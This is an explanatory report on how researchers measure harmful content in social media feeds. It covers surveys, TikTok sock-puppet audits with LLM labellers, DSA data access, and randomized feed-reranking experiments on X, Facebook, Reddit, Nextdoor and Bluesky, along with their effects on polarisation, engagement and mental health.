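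Outside surveys can compare platforms. Revealing Reality (2025) looked at children who spent between 30 minutes and two hours a day on each app and found that 31% of those using TikTok and 29% of those using X had seen high-risk content in the previous week, compared with 13% on Instagram and 5% on Snapchat. Among children who had seen people discuss their own self-harm, 12% had seen it at least ten times in a week on one platform. A second survey, by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), found that 10% of teenagers had seen content promoting eating disorders and 22% had seen content about feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal. A few kinds of high-risk content had become slightly less common since the year before, and the rest had stayed about the same.

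Survey respondents forget, and they interpret questions differently. Someone with anorexia may not regard the diet videos she enjoys as a bad experience. A survey's sponsor can also affect how its results are received. When campaign groups reported that nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds had encountered unsafe content or unwanted messages on Instagram within six months, Meta called the study biased, according to Time. A regular survey by researchers with different views might be harder to dismiss. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes plans for one in the United States, based on Meta's own questions. Haidt, unlike Hancock, blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, but they agree that independent data are lacking.

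### Scrolling and searching on TikTok

A sock-puppet audit doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. In August 2026 Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, reported on accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. They ran three accounts for each combination of country and age, and collected 36,971 different videos in two periods:

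- Around New Year 2026, the accounts only scrolled through the For You feed. This produced 14,093 videos.
- In April 2026, the accounts scrolled, searched for 21 terms linked to seven kinds of harm, and scrolled again. This produced 22,878 videos.

A video counted as harmful if it fit any of 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines, including disordered eating, self-harm, dangerous challenges, hate speech, gambling and sexually suggestive content.

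To choose a model to label videos, the researchers first had two native speakers in each country label 100 videos. The pairs agreed on 80% of the videos, for a kappa of 0.54 (as with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement), and then resolved their disagreements. The best of the four models was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received eight still frames, the caption and a transcript of each video. Its kappa against the final human labels was only 0.42. It caught 52 of the 100 videos that people considered harmful and wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones. It did worst in France, where it caught a third of the harmful videos and half of its flags were wrong.

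Gemini then labelled about 5,200 videos sampled from the full collection. The table gives the share it flagged in April, first in the feed before the search and then in the search results:

| Stated age | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9.5% → 41.5% | 44.2% → 43.1% | 12.5% → 36.7% |
| 16 | 18.9% → 49.2% | 34.4% → 45.7% | 16.8% → 37.3% |
| 19 | 6.7% → 50.4% | 6.9% → 50.4% | 23.2% → 34.6% |
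| 40 | 21.8% → 55.6% | 7.5% → 49.2% | 11.1% → 43.7% |

Searching multiplied the harmful share by 1.5 to 7.5 in ten of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were the two youngest Italian groups, whose feeds already contained many flagged videos. When the accounts went back to scrolling, the share returned to roughly its earlier level.

Saffari and Pierri acknowledge that an account searching for "blood" or "casino" is bound to find more harmful content. Their more important findings are that they saw no warnings or blocks, and that the 13-year-old accounts had little more protection than the adult ones. Between 24% and 35% of the 13-year-old accounts' search results belonged to categories that TikTok restricts to adults.

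The comparison between countries is much less reliable. In the first period, 48.6% of the videos shown to Italian 19-year-old accounts were flagged, the highest rate in the audit, compared with about 23% in France. By April, the rate for Italian accounts of the same age had fallen to 6.9% before the search. With only three accounts per combination and such large swings, the audit can't establish that Italians are generally shown more harmful videos.

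### Why similar audits disagree

An earlier pilot, also in Italy, produced far lower figures. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) ran ten accounts with a stated age of 13 and ten with a stated age just over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos in four days. During ordinary scrolling, 2.3% of the videos shown to the median younger account were harmful, compared with 3.4% for the median older account. About 28% of search results were harmful for both groups. TikTok sometimes blocked the English search term "alcohol" for the younger accounts, but the Italian "alcol" still returned results.

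Saffari and Pierri's figure for Italian 13-year-olds who only scrolled was 27.9%, about 12 times the pilot's median. Pierri worked on both studies, which used nearly identical lists of harm categories. The feeds may have changed between the studies, but the labelling also differed. In the pilot, GPT-4o read only the written descriptions, so it could easily miss a sexual or violent video with an innocent caption. When people checked 100 of the pilot's videos, half of them from searches, they judged 41 harmful, and only 59% of GPT-4o's flags were correct.

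Both audits found little overall protection for younger accounts, although both cite a study by Eltaher and colleagues in which accounts set to age 13 were shown harmful content more often than those set to age 18. The pilot's medians also don't show that flagged videos were somewhat concentrated in a few accounts. They made up 14% of the videos in one of the ten younger accounts and 25% in another.

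Amnesty International instead studied what happens once a child shows an interest in sad videos. Saffari and Pierri cite its 2023 and 2025 reports as evidence that content about self-harm and suicidal thoughts reached new teenage accounts within hours. The feeds of Saffari and Pierri's own test accounts recovered after a search, but this is weak evidence against Amnesty's findings. Those accounts moved on from each video after a second or less, which gave TikTok little indication that they liked anything in particular.

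### Drift towards polarising topics

It takes longer to test whether a feed drifts as it learns a person's interests. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues did this with 68 artificial American accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (March 2026). The topics were flat-earth beliefs, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that took its assigned side. It then used the For You feed for about an hour a day, for 9 or 15 days. GPT-4.1 read each video's details and transcript, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched its interests.

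Thirty-two accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic, and cooking soon dominated their feeds. Another 32 started with only a polarising topic but still watched any cooking videos that appeared. The eight accounts on each topic received these totals over 15 days:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

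Politics quickly grew to 60–80% of the feed and stayed there. On the other three topics, cooking gradually took over the feed. Accounts that started with one side of politics mostly kept seeing that side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided. Four other accounts watched both sides equally, but left-leaning videos still dominated their feeds, and their share grew during the test. The researchers suggest that political events in January 2026 may explain this. Some earlier audits found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos.

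These results count against the idea that TikTok pushes people deeper into whatever divisive subject they try. But the accounts also showed an interest in cooking by watching every cooking video to the end, and a person who cares only about vaccines might have had a different feed. The test also measured topics and sides, not harm. A video debunking the flat earth counted towards the flat-earth total just as one promoting it did.

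### Can artificial accounts stand in for people?

An artificial account follows a script, unlike people, who hesitate, get bored, return to a video and follow their friends. Small choices in the script can decide the result. Saffari and Pierri describe their figures as upper bounds on what the algorithm can serve under simple rules. That description seems too strong, because a teenager who lingers on videos about self-harm may well see more of them than an account that never stops scrolling.

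Earlier audits have also been hard to repeat. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce studies of what TikTok's feed responds to. One study's code was incomplete and another's was unavailable. TikTok banned five of their new accounts towards the end of the test and 15 more afterwards.

The original studies found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 the strongest influence was how long an account watched. Two accounts that behaved identically now received feeds that were about 10% similar, down from 35%. Accounts in different countries had almost nothing in common under a strict comparison of hashtags, but were around 65% similar under a looser comparison.

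Mosnar and colleagues then asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts. The data included almost all the videos watched, but lacked most of the likes and follows made through the website. The feed may never have received them. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts' likes may not have counted either, although watching videos in full was evidently enough to shape the feeds.

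Defenders of these audits can reply that a changed result is useful if the platform has changed, and that regulators need to know about such changes. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests within a short time, they got consistent results. Publishing the code and running the same audit regularly would help to separate changes in the platform from differences in method.

Comparing matched accounts also helps, because both accounts are equally artificial. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one minor and one adult who had the same interests. TikTok didn't target official advertisements at the minors' interests, but it did show the minors promotional posts by influencers and brands that matched those interests. This targeting was five to eight times as strong as that of official advertisements shown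 to adults. TikTok therefore appeared to protect children only if these posts weren't counted as advertisements.

The same objection applies to definitions of harm. In their audit, Saffari and Pierri instructed Gemini that the goal was to protect minors, and they used the same instructions for accounts representing 40-year-olds. A whisky advertisement shown to an adult could therefore count as harmful. Sexually suggestive content, much of which TikTok allows adults to see, was the largest category for every age and country. Saffari and Pierri answer part of this objection by reporting adult-only content separately from content that TikTok prohibits for everyone. They also plan to release Gemini's classifications so that critics can apply a narrower definition.

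### Donated data and access under EU law

Real people's viewing records avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. European data protection law lets people request their own records from a platform, which they can then give to researchers. Real feeds were an advantage when Griffiths and colleagues compared people with and without eating disorders, because no script could have reproduced those 91 people's habits. One study that Mosnar and colleagues cite combined donated records with artificial accounts and estimated that TikTok chose only 30–50% of videos based on a user's interests and actions.

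Donated viewing records can show whether harmful content is concentrated among particular users, because they cover many views by the same person. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and those most at risk may be the least willing to share what they watch. Researchers also can't rerun a month of someone's viewing with one habit changed, as they can with an artificial account.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, and requires those platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Pecher and colleagues argue that it also permits researchers to use artificial accounts that break a platform's terms of service, if the research concerns such risks. Access to viewing records would be more useful, because researchers could then choose users at random instead of relying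 on volunteers.

### What a test against a threshold would need

None of these audits could establish whether TikTok passed or failed, because none had a stated limit to test. A regulator could, for example, require that in any week no more than 1 in 1,000 accounts belonging to 13- to 15-year-olds receive a feed in which over 10% of videos promote disordered eating. Testing compliance would require a definition, a sample, an error rate and a pass mark.

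The definition has to specify which diet videos count as harmful, and it must stay the same between tests. When Pinterest updates the model that guides its sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that their estimates agree. A regulator could do the same whenever the rubric or the labelling model changes.

Sampling should start with accounts. If 1 in 1,000 accounts exceeded the limit, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no violations in 3,000 accounts would therefore be good evidence that the platform met the limit. Labelling 200 videos from each account would require 600,000 verdicts. Saffari and Pierri paid about $50 for more than 10,000 verdicts, so at that rate the labelling might cost around $3,000. Getting the platform's records would be much harder.

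The error rate matters most when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of harmful items the labeller catches, and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose 0.1% of videos are harmful, r is 90% and f is 1%. The labeller will flag about 1.09% of videos, 11 times the true share. The formula recovers 0.1%, but only if the estimate of f is very accurate. If the researchers believe that f is 0.9%, it will give 0.21%, more than double the true share.

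In Saffari and Pierri's check, f was 24/190, or about 13%. Several feeds in the table have a measured share below that, so the formula gives a negative amount of harm for them. The error rate on the 300 checked videos therefore probably doesn't apply to every feed, and the researchers warn that it may not.

Some of these mistakes affect a test for concentration less. With f at 1%, an account that received no harmful videos would have about 2 of its 200 videos wrongly flagged, far below the limit of 20. But errors can cluster on one account. Someone who follows recovery stories might have 30 of them wrongly flagged as promoting eating disorders, which would put the account over the limit.

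The pass mark must specify what happens when the result is uncertain. If the regulator has to prove that a platform exceeded the limit, the platform has little reason to share more data, because a small sample makes a breach harder to prove. Requiring the platform to prove that it stayed within the limit gives it good reason to open its records, since a small sample then counts against it.

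## Measuring whether changed rankings help people

A platform could pass an audit like this without making anyone healthier or happier. Audits count what appears on the screen, and that count can fall while the amount of harm stays the same. People may find the missing posts on another app, or the posts may never have hurt them. Some may even have helped, for instance by showing viewers what their friends were arguing about.

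Researchers can test how a change in ranking affects people by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group and leaving everyone else's alone. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the feed is the likely cause. Comparing heavy and light viewers can't establish this, because people's moods affect what they watch.

### Reordering feeds without the platform's help

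For years, only platforms could run such experiments on their own feeds. Outsiders can now do it with a browser extension, a small program that people add to their web browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one to reorder feeds on X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook and Reddit. It has five steps:

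1. Volunteers install the extension and answer a survey. The researchers assign each person at random to a treatment group or a control group.
2. When someone opens the site, the extension intercepts the first batch of posts, usually a few dozen.
3. It sends their text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post.
4. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the browser displays them. The control group's posts make the same trip and come back unchanged, so both groups wait equally long.
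5. Everyone answers the survey again later.

In the simplest analysis, the effect is the treatment group's change minus the control group's change:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose warmth towards the other party rises from 30 to 33 degrees in the treatment group and from 30 to 31 in the control group. The effect is the difference between the two rises, 2 degrees. Subtracting the control group's rise removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as an election campaign.

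The extension works only in a browser, so the feeds on people's phones stay the same. It can reorder only the posts the platform sends, unless the researchers collect and add others. In Stray and colleagues' version, photographs and videos without text keep their positions.

### Less partisan hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues wanted to know whether Jia and colleagues' label for antidemocratic attitudes would work on people's own feeds. An LLM counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

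In summer 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political completed the ten-day study. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed without removing them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the viewer's politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

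| Change compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The opposite result in the second experiment makes it less likely that the improvement arose by chance. About three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

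The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the warmer feelings last.

Jia and colleagues found a reduction of about 5 points using entirely political feeds. Piccardi and colleagues studied ordinary feeds, in which about 11% of posts were hostile, so their effect of 2 degrees is a better guide to what a platform might achieve in a week.

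The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), has the same number of participants and a shift of about two points in each direction, but the findings on engagement seem to have changed. In the 2024 preprint, neither experiment significantly affected time spent on X, the number of visits, or the rates at which people liked and reposted posts. Two reports on the published article, ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, say that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. A platform's revenue depends on total time and engagement, so moving hostile posts down may still reduce it.

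### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. They tested all five with 9,386 American adults on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
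| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected people in both parties to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of a person's daily posts |

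The second ranking works like a harm penalty. The team had to drop some planned scores because the nuance score mostly measured comment length, and the profanity and flirtation scores flagged too many constructive comments.

Averaged over the five rankings, an index of partisan hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would be less hostile than a randomly chosen untreated person about 50.8% of the time. Two of the rankings had significant effects when tested separately: Add News (−0.044) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.042).

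The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but that study measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, the gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, and not everyone would count that as an improvement. Trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

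Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations). The survey asked whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Add News also had the largest estimated effect on hostility. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

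The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, measured by questions such as how often people had felt cheerful, calm and rested. They also had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or knowledge of the news, even though one of them, Add News, was meant to inform people.

The evidence for lower hostility (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence for worse experiences (p < 0.01). A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the change had no effect. The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if the change had no effect on any outcome. All five rankings shifted hostility in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

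It is hard to recruit people for such studies. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But people willing to keep a research extension installed for months may not be typical users.

### Hiding offensive posts on Nextdoor

The people in these experiments knew they had joined a study. Nextdoor, where people use their real names to talk to their neighbours, ran two trials itself, each with 100,000 users. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports an analysis of these trials by two outside researchers.

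The first trial, in 2022, hid offensive comments only after a user had reported them. By then many people had already read them, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The second trial, which began in November 2023, used Perspective to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, then hid those scoring 0.70 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Based on the averages in the paper, views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

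In both trials, people visited as often as the control group and read, wrote and reacted as much. They also wrote just as many offensive posts and comments. The only other change was that the comments people saw in the second trial became very slightly less toxic. The trials had enough participants to detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations.

The second trial only partly rules out a weak intervention as the explanation, contrary to what Grüning and Katsaros argue. In its control group, only about 1 in 1,700 post views and 1 in 400 comment views involved offensive content, so hiding nearly all of it made almost no difference to what most people read. A 95% cut on a platform full of abuse might have a larger effect.

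The filter also gave authors little reason to change. Nobody told them that it had hidden their posts, and neighbours outside the test group could still see and answer those posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook comments by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people were less likely to write similar comments after the platform removed one of theirs and notified them. Hiding comments silently had no such effect. This is evidence for telling authors about demotions, a practice that people usually defend on grounds of fairness.

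The trials recorded what people did, but not how they felt. A user who stopped seeing insults from neighbours might have become happier or more trusting without visiting more often, and neither trial would have detected the change.

### The engagement cost of reducing harm

A platform that expects to lose money by reducing harm has a reason not to try. The experiments give different answers about the size of that loss:

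| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, on X | Hostile political posts moved down | None significant in the preprint; less time and fewer likes in reports on the published version |
| Stray and colleagues, on three platforms | Average of five rankings | Daily use down 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, up 19 on X |
| Grüning and Katsaros, on Nextdoor | Offensive posts and comments hidden | No significant change |

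*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss for platforms. The researchers' extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those sites, including about 10% less on Facebook, and saw fewer advertisements. They replaced some of that time with visits to other sites, so a platform that acts alone may lose part of its audience to rivals. This is an argument for rules that apply to every platform at once.

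Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in how much content the researchers removed. Nextdoor's filter hid a tiny fraction of what people would have seen, so there was little for them to miss. Moving a post down is also milder than hiding it, because people who keep scrolling can still find it.

The increase on X is harder to explain. Four of the five rankings appeared to raise time on X, while Diverse Approval reduced it. If X had already found the ranking that keeps people longest, changing it for other reasons should have reduced the time they spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform must choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. Their paper's title refers to reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", a description that fits X better than Facebook or Reddit.

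Time spent is also a poor guide to whether people like the result. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test on Bluesky of a feed that limited the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. People given this feed saw less toxicity and outrage than those with an engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. The Challenge's participants spent more time on X but reported slightly worse experiences across the three platforms. A ranking change can affect users' enjoyment, their time on the site and the platform's income differently.

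### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured mental health directly in 664 adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. An extension hid toxic posts and comments from the treatment group for six weeks. All participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression.

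Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse. An index combining the two questionnaires rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The average changes on the original scales were small, at 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. Symptoms were still higher at a follow-up twelve weeks after the start.

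The researchers had a good check on the alternative explanation that any gaps in a feed annoy people. They hid a similar share of randomly chosen non-toxic posts from some of the control group, and those users' mental health didn't change.

Loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the treatment group, may explain the result. Rude posts often come from friends, relatives and political allies, so hiding them also hides what those people are discussing. The effect was larger for participants who saw more posts from ordinary people and fewer from organisations and big creators. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. People also rated themselves less favourably compared with others, possibly because they saw less bad behaviour.

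The extension hid anything with a Perspective score above 0.33, the point at which roughly a third of raters would call it toxic. Many of the hidden posts were therefore ones that most raters would not have called toxic. Nextdoor's cutoff of 0.70 would have left those posts visible, and the trial can't show whether hiding only the worst abuse would also make people lonelier.

One trial with 664 people is not enough evidence to justify redesigning a feed. The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on well-being, even though one of its rankings moved toxic posts down. The two results are compatible, because users in the Challenge could still reach those posts and its survey measured good moods instead of symptoms. Still, the smaller trial is direct evidence that a feed can become less toxic while its readers feel worse.

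It also measured effects only on the people reading. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that hateful posts can hurt others, and cite strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can reduce hate crimes. A policy that makes readers slightly lonelier could still be worth having because it protects the people the posts attack. The researchers suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions. Both ideas would keep readers in touch with people they know but do less for a victim whose attackers are ordinary users.

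### Why the results differ

Before the browser-extension studies, the best-known experiments were those academics ran with Meta around the 2020 American election. According to Stray and colleagues, the researchers tried removing reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources, removing political advertisements, and switching people to a chronological feed. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The Decoder points out that Meta had to approve each change in advance.

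An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks that Piccardi and colleagues' results directly challenge this earlier work, but the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and some friendly ones, and adds others of both kinds, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts. It is quite possible that an untargeted change has no effect while a targeted one has a small effect.

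Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in a more recent experiment. Digital Content Next reports that they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed people's feelings about the other party. But switching it on made their opinions more conservative on several topics, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the effect came from amplifying engaging content, not from persuading people directly.

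Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, possibly because it had led people to follow new conservative accounts, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. If so, an experiment that removes a harmful ranking can underestimate the harm already done, and it may find no effect after a few weeks only because that harm is slow to reverse.

Some of the other differences arise because the studies measured different outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt, while the Nextdoor trials measured what people did. People can feel warmer towards their opponents without changing how they post. Warmer feelings also don't guarantee more important changes, since the Challenge reduced hostility without affecting support for partisan violence.

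Most of the extension studies probably underestimate the effect a platform could have, because they don't change what people see on their phones. The Challenge accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the extension hid 90% of the toxic posts on the computer of someone at that minimum, and their phone showed a similar mix of posts, their total exposure to toxic posts would fall by only 27%.

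These experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, calmer posts might spread more widely, and politicians and journalists might write more of them to reach an audience. Stray and colleagues expect such network effects to increase the benefit. That is plausible but untested, and people could also learn to write hostile posts that the classifier misses. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole regions or communities at once and compare them with others.

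Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of one week of changed rankings. Over a longer period, the effect might fade as people get used to the new feed, or grow as they see less hostility month after month. In the Challenge, most people had at least three months of altered feeds before the final survey. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust, so they think the small effect would last as long as the ranking stayed in place.

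### Self-harm and body image

None of these experiments targeted videos about self-harm, eating disorders or body image, although such videos are central to the legal cases against platforms. The evidence about them is mostly observational. Griffiths and colleagues' records show what TikTok delivered to people with eating disorders, but not how those people would have fared with a different feed.

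Piccardi and colleagues could add hostile political posts to people's feeds for a week because the likely harm was mild and brief. No responsible ethics board would let researchers add self-harm videos to a teenager's feed. Researchers could instead reduce the number of such videos for some people and leave the control group's feeds unchanged, since the platform would have shown that group the same videos anyway. But the researchers would be watching vulnerable people receive material that the researchers believe is dangerous, and would need a rule for when to step in.

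The trial in which hiding toxic posts worsened anxiety and depression is a reason to test the limit before applying it to everyone. Someone with an eating disorder may find the only people who understand her in the same feed that makes her worse, and a crude filter could remove those people along with the harmful posts.

The practical problems are just as serious, because teenagers mostly use these apps on their phones, where extensions don't work, and many of the relevant videos have little text for a model to read. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* reports that Piccardi's team is exploring a version for apps, which is technically harder, and plans to study other changes to feeds. One of the researchers mentioned well-being and mental health as possible subjects.

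Serious outcomes are also rare, so an experiment needs many participants. Suppose 5% of teenagers in a study have severe symptoms of an eating disorder, and a limit on diet videos would reduce that to 4%. Researchers would need about 6,700 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far more to detect a change in suicide attempts, which are much rarer.

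Only a platform can easily reach that many people, and it could do so without denying anyone a safeguard for long. Nextdoor introduced its first comment filter in five waves over about two months. A platform could introduce a limit on diet videos in the same way, randomly choose who gets it first, and ask consenting users about their symptoms before the last group receives it. Outside researchers would need to control the analysis and be free to publish it, as Grüning and Katsaros were. The waves would need to be far enough apart for symptoms to change, and the platform should agree in advance to stop if one group clearly gets worse.
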